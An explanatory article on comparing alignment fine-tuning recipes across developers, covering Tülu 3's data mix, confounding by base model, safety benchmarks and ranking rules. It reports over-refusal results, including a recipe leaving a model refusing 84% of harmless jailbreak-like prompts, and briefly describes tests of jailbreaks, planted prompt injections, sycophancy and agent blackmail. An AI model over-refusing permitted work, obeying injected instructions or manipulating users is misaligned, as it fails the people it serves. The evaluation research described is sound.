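# Comparing Alignment Fine-Tuning Recipes from Different Developers

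## What a fine-tuning recipe is and why released models do not reveal its effect

Developers build a conversational language model in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. During fine-tuning, which much of the literature calls post-training, the developer trains the base model on a smaller, much more carefully chosen set of material until it behaves as an assistant. Alignment fine-tuning is the part of this work that concerns safe and cooperative conduct, such as refusing to help with serious harm while still answering harmless requests.

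Each developer fine-tunes with its own data, methods and tests, and usually on its own base model. Running one test on all the released models is useful to a buyer, but a researcher can learn little from it about which fine-tuning works better, because the models differ in nearly everything else too.

### The stages of fine-tuning

Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model to reproduce those responses. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with responses that decline them.

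Preference optimisation usually follows. Each prompt now carries two responses, one of which a person or another model has rated higher, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, maximises the average over all pairs of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

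Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* is the chosen response and *y_r* is the rejected one. π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the same model before this stage began, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying fixed responses. A reward function scores these answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. With "verifiable" rewards, the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number in a maths answer is correct.

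Developers have rearranged these stages considerably. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how recipes changed between 2022 and 2026. OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, made a single pass through SFT, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning. In the 2026 pattern the survey describes, a developer trains several specialist models and then merges them into one. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each word closer to the relevant specialist's. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten of these specialists. In such a pipeline, other models take the place of much of the training data.

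### What went into Tülu 3

An older, simpler pipeline is a better example because its developers published nearly all of it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts, which break down by purpose as follows.

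| Purpose | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% |

Alignment in the narrow sense takes up less than an eighth of the mix. Of the safety prompts, 10,983 come from CoCoNot, a collection of unsafe, incomplete or unanswerable requests that an assistant should not simply carry out. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supply 50,000 prompts, which include harmful and benign requests, both direct and disguised. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting cases like these helped reduce over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

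The origin of the responses matters as much as the prompts. The Tülu 3 team generally kept responses written by people or leading models. Where responses were missing or came from a weaker model, as with WildGuardMix, the team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write new ones. Tülu 3 therefore learned how to refuse partly from an OpenAI model's responses. The team also discarded empty responses, responses that mentioned a model or its developer, and material that overlapped with its tests. It chose the proportions by adding and removing datasets and comparing the scores of Llama models trained on each version.

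The DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter model used 271,409 pairs of responses. For each prompt, the team drew four responses from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each one for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. Reinforcement learning used another 29,946 prompts, none of them about safety. About half were maths problems, and half were instructions with checkable constraints.

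All of this makes up the data recipe, which covers the examples, how the team made and filtered them, and the proportions of the mix. The full recipe adds the training method, its settings and the compute budget. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the settings included two passes through the SFT data at a learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and one pass through the preference pairs at a tenth of that rate. The final training runs took about 190 GPU-hours for SFT, 80 for DPO and 520 for reinforcement learning.

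Researchers use the word "recipe" on its own more loosely. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a later release from the same institute, use it for the data and method of a single training stage, including pretraining. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) uses it to cover the algorithm, the data, the trainer's curation choices and the output format together. As the paper acknowledges, its comparison of Meta's own fine-tuning with Tülu 3 on one Llama base therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm.

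A full recipe involves many choices besides the data. In preliminary trials, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) tested every combination of six learning rates, four batch sizes, two levels of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and two ways of updating the model. That made 96 settings for SFT alone, each tried on six small datasets.

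A data recipe can also be hard to separate from its base model. In 19,444 of Tülu 3's preference pairs, one of the two responses came from the team's own SFT model. Applying the recipe to a different base model means either reusing those responses, which the new model did not write, or generating new ones, which changes the data.

### Three questions about one score

A model's result on a safety test depends on at least six things:

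**score = f(base model, data, method, budget, seed, test)**

The seed is the number that determines random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. The test includes the prompts and the human or machine judge that scores the responses. People who ask whose alignment training is better may mean any of three comparisons, each of which holds different arguments of the function fixed.

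| | Which released model behaves better? | Which full recipe works better on a given base model? | Which data recipe works better with the method fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | differs | same | same |
| Data | differs | differs | differs |
| Method | differs | differs | same |
| Budget | differs | part of the recipe | same |
| Seed | usually one run each | ideally several runs | ideally several runs |
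| Test | same | same | same |

People choosing a product need the comparison of released models, and they do not need to know why one model is safer. A developer choosing a pipeline for a base model it already has needs the comparison of full recipes. People deciding what examples to write need the comparison of data recipes.

Lambert and colleagues measure safety as an average over six benchmarks, which mostly score how often a model refuses harmful requests. Two of them also give credit for answering harmless ones. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 85.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 75.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 75.0. Tülu 3 and Meta's model were trained from the same base model, so the gap between them is evidence about their full recipes, though it does not isolate the effect of their data. Qwen has a different base model, so its similar gap with Tülu 3 shows only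 how the released models differ.

The team tested the effect of the data separately by leaving the three safety datasets out of the SFT mix. The SFT model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills barely changed. This doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data, because removing 12% of the examples also shortens training unless something replaces them, but a drop of 18 points is much too large to attribute to shorter training.

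Holding the method fixed can also mislead, because the chosen settings may suit one dataset better than another. With a 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues tried two preference mixes at several learning rates. One mix had the higher average across all their tests at 5 × 10⁻⁷ (72.74 to 71.14), but the other did at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (74.35 to 71.17). Some of this may be luck, since the scores of three SFT runs at the same model size, identical except for the seed, spread over 2.6 points. Still, a researcher who had tried only one of these rates would have reported a different winner depending on which rate they chose. A fairer comparison gives each data recipe the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

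### How a worse recipe can yield a safer model

An invented example shows how far comparing released models can mislead. Two developers have base models P and Q and full recipes A and B. Suppose somebody could train all four combinations of base model and recipe. The figures are rates of harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests that a model carries out, so lower is better.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
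|---|---|---|
| Base P | **10%** (released) | 15% |
| Base Q | 5% | **8%** (released) |

Recipe A is better on both base models, by 5 percentage points on P and 3 on Q. But the public sees only the two cells in bold, which are the released models. The one made with recipe B complies with 8% of harmful requests and the one made with recipe A with 10%, so anyone who judges the recipes by the released models will wrongly conclude that B is better.

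Going from the released B model to the released A model changes both the base (from Q to P) and the recipe (from B to A). If the base changes first, the rate rises by 7 points (from 8% to 15%), and the change of recipe then lowers it by 5 (from 15% to 10%). If the recipe changes first, the rate falls by 3 points (from 8% to 5%) and then rises by 5 (from 5% to 10%). Both orders give the 2-point increase that the public observes. Recipe A does better than recipe B on either base, but the released models hide this because A started from a worse base.

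Statisticians call this confounding: two possible causes vary together, so the data cannot show how much of the effect comes from each. A larger test would not help, because a million prompts per model would make the 10% and the 8% very precise but leave the other two cells empty. The released scores are consistent with B on P giving 7% and A on Q giving 11%, in which case recipe B would be better on both bases. Nobody has trained those two models, so the scores do not establish which recipe is better.

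In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built a real grid of the same shape, though they measured general ability rather than safety. They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, on each of two open SFT datasets, with the training settings held fixed. The datasets were the Tülu 3 mix and SmolTalk, which SmolLM2's own developers had used. The results, averaged over 14 benchmarks, were as follows:

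| | Tülu 3 mix | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.32 | 51.38 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 |

The developers' own pairings, the Tülu 3 mix on Llama and SmolTalk on SmolLM2, fall on the same diagonal as in the invented example. Between those two models, the Tülu 3 mix scores nearly 15 points higher. When the two datasets are compared on the same base, SmolTalk scores higher both times, by a point on Llama and by a margin too small to rely on with SmolLM2. Nobody would attribute the 15-point gap to the data here, since Llama has almost five times as many parameters as SmolLM2. If the same gap appeared between two closed models of unknown size and history, readers would not have that information to guard against the mistake.

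### What developers withhold

Filling in the missing cells requires access to both recipes and both base models, which no outsider has for the leading commercial systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long but describes training in less than one page. The company says it trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data, then fine-tuned it toward the values in its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, adds some categories: prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, chats from users who allow it, and synthetic text, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models. It contains no fine-tuning examples, mixing proportions or training settings.

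Anthropic is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, but the indicators and the set of companies had changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

An outsider can run a model and fine-tune it further if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it run, but the weights alone are not enough to repeat the developer's own fine-tuning. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish the weights of their flagship models, yet Wan and colleagues gave the three an average score of only 30. Sometimes the developer also withholds the base model, which is the starting point for fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released the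 one behind Qwen 3 32B.

Without a base model, researchers cannot make even the simplest comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. For this reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether fine-tuning makes models invent references, limits its main tests to open models. In comparisons between closed models, the effect of fine-tuning cannot be separated from other differences between the models. The study follows two Tülu 3 models and one from the earlier OLMo 2 family through every stage, starting with the base model.

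When a developer publishes a fine-tuning recipe in full, others can apply it to a different base model. The Allen Institute released the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of Olmo 3, so *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) could apply most of Olmo 3's recipe to its own pretrained models. It used 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs, but left out the reinforcement learning.

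## Deciding what counts as more aligned

A well-controlled experiment can show that one recipe raised a score more than another. Whether the resulting model is more aligned depends on which behaviour the score measures and whose idea of good behaviour it reflects. These choices can reverse a ranking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares training methods on five dimensions. DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses marked as good or bad, did best on factual accuracy. DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, did best on safety. KTO therefore ranks above PPO on factual accuracy but below it on safety.

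### Five kinds of behaviour

Researchers most often test whether a model refuses harmful requests. HarmBench, for example, sends the model requests for help with illegal or dangerous acts, and a judge decides whether each response provides that help. Testers often disguise such requests as role-play or fiction, a trick called a jailbreak.

Over-refusal is the opposite error. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found that some models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. The word names a standard feature of the language and has nothing to do with hacking.

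Honesty is harder to test because it differs from being right. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) makes the usual distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the speaker believes. A model that repeats an error it learned in pretraining is honest but not truthful. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, measures only truthfulness.

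A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user rejects sound criticism of a business plan and mentions having worked with a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains the criticism and fails if it drops it because of the user's credential.

Conduct as an agent is what a model does when it can use tools such as email or a web browser. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several agent tests on the same 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out multi-step harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads. R-Judge tests whether the model can tell if records of other agents' actions are safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 (0.89 out of 1), but on R-Judge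 it correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

### How a model that refuses everything wins

A model that refuses every message gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Real recipes can move models a long way toward refusing everything. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) showed this with two Llama models that Meta had already fine-tuned.

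The team sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts from the model they were about to train. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. The team kept the prompts that only sometimes succeeded, about 2,400 per model, and ranked them by how often they did. They then fine-tuned each model on either the hardest half or a random half, using one of the model's own safe responses as the target for each prompt. In two further versions, harmful prompts alternated with harmless ones that were written like jailbreaks and paired with responses that answered them. A control version used only ordinary harmless prompts.

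The table gives two rates for each model from the WildJailbreak test set, and lower is better for both. "Harmful" is the share of jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful response, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B harmful | 8B over-refusal | 3B harmful | 3B over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
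| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Judged only on harmful responses, the hardest-half recipe is the best choice for the 8-billion-parameter model, because it cut them by four-fifths. But the resulting model refuses 84% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. It also refuses 32% of plainly harmless prompts from another test set, up from 4.5%. Fine-tuning alone does not explain this, since over-refusal rose by 10 points in the control version, compared with 61 for the hardest half. Mixing in harmless prompts reversed much of the increase in over-refusal but led to a few more harmful responses.

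Tests of judgement can have the same flaw. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives a recall of 1, a precision of π, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Labeling every record unsafe earns an F1 score of 0.690 when 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer only 0.5. A harmful-request test needs a similar correction, and pairing it with an over-refusal test provides one.

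### Whether alignment is one quality

The choice of test would matter less if models that did well on one of these behaviours also did well on the rest. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark using a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong from weak models. They then looked for a small number of underlying factors that could explain the pattern of abilities in the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%.

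One of the three was strictness in refusing. Ability on two harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with ability on an over-refusal benchmark (between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. An unweighted average of the eight benchmarks is misleading because five reward refusing harmful requests and only one penalises over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get nearly full marks on those five.

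Petrova and Burden reached a different conclusion after testing 24 models on 904 scenarios. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on others, with self-preservation the main exception.

The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden's judge gives top marks only to a response that is both appropriate and helpful, so a needless refusal loses points within each scenario. The benchmarks used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mostly score refusing and helping separately, which exposes the trade-off between them. Both studies also compare finished models from many developers. A developer who works hard on safety probably works on many behaviours at once, which would produce a general factor even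 if no single change to the training data improved them all. Gupta and colleagues changed only the data, and one behaviour improved while another got worse.

### What models do when principles conflict

Naming the behaviours does not determine what a good response is when two reasonable aims conflict. Developers address this in model specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. Zhang and colleagues tested how far these documents resolve such conflicts.

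The team started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's request that forced a choice between the two values, as well as versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of them. In one request, the user asks for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. After filtering, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios and identified a diverse subset of about 300,000.

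Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. For each of the two values, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible responses, from 6 (strongly favouring the value) to 0 (strongly opposing it), and a judge model placed every response on that scale. The disagreement on a scenario *x* is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\left(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\right)$$

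Here *r* with the index *i* is model *i*'s score for the value *v*. The team treated a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six models scoring 3 and the other six scoring 6 would give a standard deviation of 1.5. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the twelve did in more than 70,000. Since the scenarios were built to provoke conflict, these counts are weak evidence of how often models differ in ordinary use.

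Some of the differences were between developers. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models to efficiency, and Gemini and Grok to emotional depth. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often responded differently from the other models. Grok 4 answered requests that the others treated as harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused some that the others treated as harmless. A count of unusual responses alone would not show this difference.

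The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, with three models voting on whether each response complied. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Within the high-disagreement set, the rate ranged from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues attribute these joint failures to contradictions in the specification, such as an instruction to assume good intentions that conflicts with safety restrictions. Harder requests may explain part of the increase, since at least one model failed in 82% of the high-disagreement scenarios and 24% of the random ones.

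Compliance ratings also missed real differences between responses. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, and the judges rated them all compliant, even though some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others only refused. The judges agreed only moderately on which responses complied (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), often because they interpreted the same principle differently.

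### The developer's standard or a common one

One way to judge a model is by its own developer's specification. The argument for this is that a recipe is meant to achieve the developer's aims. If a developer wants its model to write the shoplifting story and the model writes it, the training has worked. An outsider who marks the model down for this is disagreeing with the developer's values, which doesn't show that the recipe failed.

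But a developer can then improve its score by making its specification vaguer or more permissive, and so easier to satisfy. Two developers with opposite rules about the story could both receive full marks for opposite behaviour, so the scores would not help a parent or a regulator decide which model to let children use. The method also requires published specifications. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's because it was the only detailed public one in 2025.

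A common standard makes the scores comparable and keeps developers from choosing the criteria they are judged by. It also suits the many harms that are equally bad whatever a company has written down. But somebody has to choose the standard, and it can favour the developer whose values it resembles. In a blog post about the stress test, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values came from conversations with Claude and that Claude models did most of the judging. They also note that pretraining data and other influences may have caused some of the differences they found, so even a clear difference in character need not come from the specification.

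A common standard is better for comparing data recipes, because a difference in scores is hard to interpret if the recipes were designed for different targets. The standard can be one developer's specification, as long as both recipes are built to meet it. Where two companies deliberately want different things, researchers can report that difference separately without calling either model less aligned. For released products, it makes sense to report both how a model does on a common set of serious harms and how closely it follows its developer's promises.

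### Safety scores that track general ability

A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Ren and colleagues argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a developer can present a model that is only more capable as a safer one. They call this safetywashing.

Their method begins with a table of scores for 26 fine-tuned chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounts for about 71% of the variation among these models. A model's capabilities score is its position along this component:

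$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

where *B* is the rescaled table and *PC₁* holds the weights. They then rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score and compute the correlation between the two rankings, which is Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

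| Benchmark | Safe result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
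| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with the capabilities score more strongly than that, so they are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are entangled with capability in this way.

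A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits users. But the correlation makes a higher score weaker evidence of better safety training. The negative correlations also show that capability can count against a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which someone might judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

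Later work supports the warning about particular benchmarks more than it supports any general rule. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, finds that this tendency is largely unrelated to a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous responses. The paper treats this rating as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues included an earlier version of the same leaderboard among their alignment benchmarks.

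Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This capability score correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, with wide margins of error. The results also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. That second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust such figures from small samples.

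The problem shrinks when two recipes start from the same base model, because the resulting models share most of their capability. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is one example. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy is 0.96. Some of the problem remains even with a shared base model, because a recipe with as much mathematics as Tülu 3's may improve general reasoning and so raise scores on safety tests that depend on it.

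### Turning several scores into a ranking

Scores on different tests need a common scale before anyone can combine them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents compete to devise fine-tuning methods, uses the closed fraction:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the recipe, and the optimum is the best possible score. A result of 1 means the recipe closed the whole gap between them, 0 means no change, and a negative number means the model got worse. Going from 50 to 55 out of 100 gives 0.1, while going from 90 to 95 gives 0.5, although both are gains of five points. Giving the second gain more credit is reasonable if the last few failures are the hardest to remove, but it also means small measurement errors can change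 the result a lot when the baseline is near the optimum.

The least controversial way to rank recipes is Pareto dominance. One recipe dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On a second pair of tests in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the untouched 8-billion-parameter Llama dominates the version trained on the mixed random half, with fewer harmful responses (3.2% against 4.4%) and fewer needless refusals (20.2% against 39.8%). Often, though, neither recipe dominates. In the same study, the mixed models refuse less than the unmixed ones but produce more harmful responses, so neither kind dominates the other, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed recipes as strictly better trade-offs.

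Choosing between such models requires an exchange rate. Suppose that preventing one percentage point of harmful responses is worth *k* points of over-refusal. On the WildJailbreak figures for the 8-billion-parameter model, simple arithmetic gives four different winners:

| Value of *k* | Best model |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Starting model |
| 2.1 to 6.8 | Random half, mixed |
| 6.8 to 11.6 | Hardest half, mixed |
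| Above 11.6 | Hardest half |

The right value of *k* depends on how bad the harms are, how many users make each kind of request, and how much a refusal hurts them, and no experiment can supply it. A company that runs a homework helper and one that runs a chemistry assistant could reasonably choose different values.

An average also implies how large a gain on one test makes up for a loss on another, even if nobody states it. For example, recipe A might have closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests, while recipe B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A does better on the first two tests and B does better on the third. The arithmetic mean adds the three numbers and divides by three, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root.

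| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.57 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.56 | B |

With the arithmetic mean, A's two excellent results offset its near-failure on the third test. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling a score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as doubling one from 0.45 to 0.9. It suits cases where every behaviour is essential, such as a model that must be honest and must also refuse to help with weapons, while the arithmetic mean suits cases where a gain in one behaviour can make up for a weakness in another.

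In the automated-researcher study, the geometric mean is zero if any test is at or below its baseline. By that rule, all four recipes that Gupta and colleagues trained on harmful prompts would score zero on the WildJailbreak pair, because each increased over-refusal. A zero seems right for the model that refuses 84% of harmless prompts, but it would be harsh for a recipe that eliminated harmful responses and raised over-refusal by half a point, especially if that increase was due to chance.

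Some requirements work better as a pass/fail check than as part of an average. The same study disqualifies a recipe if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability test lies entirely below the starting model's interval. This rules out recipes that improve safety by making the model less capable, but the check is less strict when the test has fewer questions. With 100 questions and a starting score of 70%, each interval extends roughly 9 points either way, so a model could lose about 18 points and still pass. With 10,000 questions, it could lose about 2.

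### Fixing the rule in advance

Since several of these rules are defensible, a researcher who waits for the results before choosing one can usually find a rule that favours the preferred recipe. Someone who hoped A would win could report the arithmetic mean because it is simple and widely used, while someone who hoped for B could argue that a safe model must not have a serious weakness. Both justifications are true, and neither researcher need be dishonest, because a rule that produces the expected winner naturally looks more sensible to the person choosing it. Readers who see only the published rule cannot tell whether it was chosen before or after the results.

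Researchers should therefore write down the behaviours, standard, tests, weights and capability limits before they score any trained model, preferably somewhere with an independent date. Recent studies only partly do this. Gupta and colleagues chose to report results at the halfway point of their harmful prompts after looking at how difficulty was distributed, which they list as a limitation. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and rules before each stage, but without an independent timestamp, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. For these reasons, they call all their analyses exploratory.

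A ranking rule fixed in advance can turn out to be flawed. For example, it might put a model that refuses nearly everything first because nobody thought to include an over-refusal test. The researchers should then add the missing test and publish the rankings under both the original and revised rules. They should also publish the separate scores for each behaviour so that readers can apply their own weights.

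## Training rival recipes on the same base model

Once researchers have chosen an outcome to measure, they can run a controlled comparison of two recipes by training copies of one base model and changing only the part under study. OpenAI did this for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which compares training a model to refuse dangerous requests with training it to give the most helpful response that is still safe. The two models had the same architecture, pretraining corpus, amount of safety training and other fine-tuning data, and were meant to differ only in safety strategy.

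The company also compared two of its products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Each used one of the same two strategies, but they also differed in architecture, training data and overall ability. Both pairs showed similar patterns, which makes it more likely that the safety strategy explains the difference between the products too.

### The steps

The researcher first chooses base models, preferably at least two from different families, because a recipe can have side effects on one that it doesn't have on another. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares SFT with a method that trains a model on its own responses, generated during training. On a test of safety awareness, the newer method beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third. On a companion test of over-refusal, where higher is better, two models stayed at or above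 their starting scores, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81. A study that used only Llama would have reported a drop that the other two models did not have.

The researcher next obtains each dataset in the form its developer used and converts both to one format with the same speaker markers. The researcher then removes test questions from both, using the same rule. The developers of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk had already searched their data for runs of words that also appear in tests, but they could only search for tests they had in mind, so a new test may still overlap with one dataset more than the other.

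After that, the researcher keeps the training method the same, matches the budgets, looks for good settings for each dataset, and trains the models, ideally several times with different seeds.

Researchers then run the same tests on every model, with the same prompts, standing instructions before each conversation, judge and decoding settings. Decoding settings control how randomly a model picks its words and how long its response can be. A short length limit, for example, can cut off a response before its harmful part and make a long-winded model look safe.

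One safety test is rarely enough to judge a fine-tuned model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The fine-tuned model was clearly less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails.

### Equal budgets and equal tuning

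Two datasets almost never have the same number of examples or the same average example length, so the researcher has to decide what to hold equal. Suppose dataset A contains short exchanges of 200 tokens (word fragments) and dataset B contains conversations of 800 tokens. Training on 10,000 examples from each uses 2 million tokens of A and 8 million of B. Matching B's 8 million tokens would take 40,000 examples of A. B could produce better results than A with equal examples and worse results with equal tokens, and both findings would be correct.

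| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Which data teaches more per example? | Length of training |
| Tokens | Which data teaches more per unit of text? | Number of examples, computing cost |
| Compute | Which recipe does more with the same machine time? | Amount of data |
| Tuning attempts, with each recipe at its best | Which recipe is better if cost hardly matters? | Data, tokens and compute |

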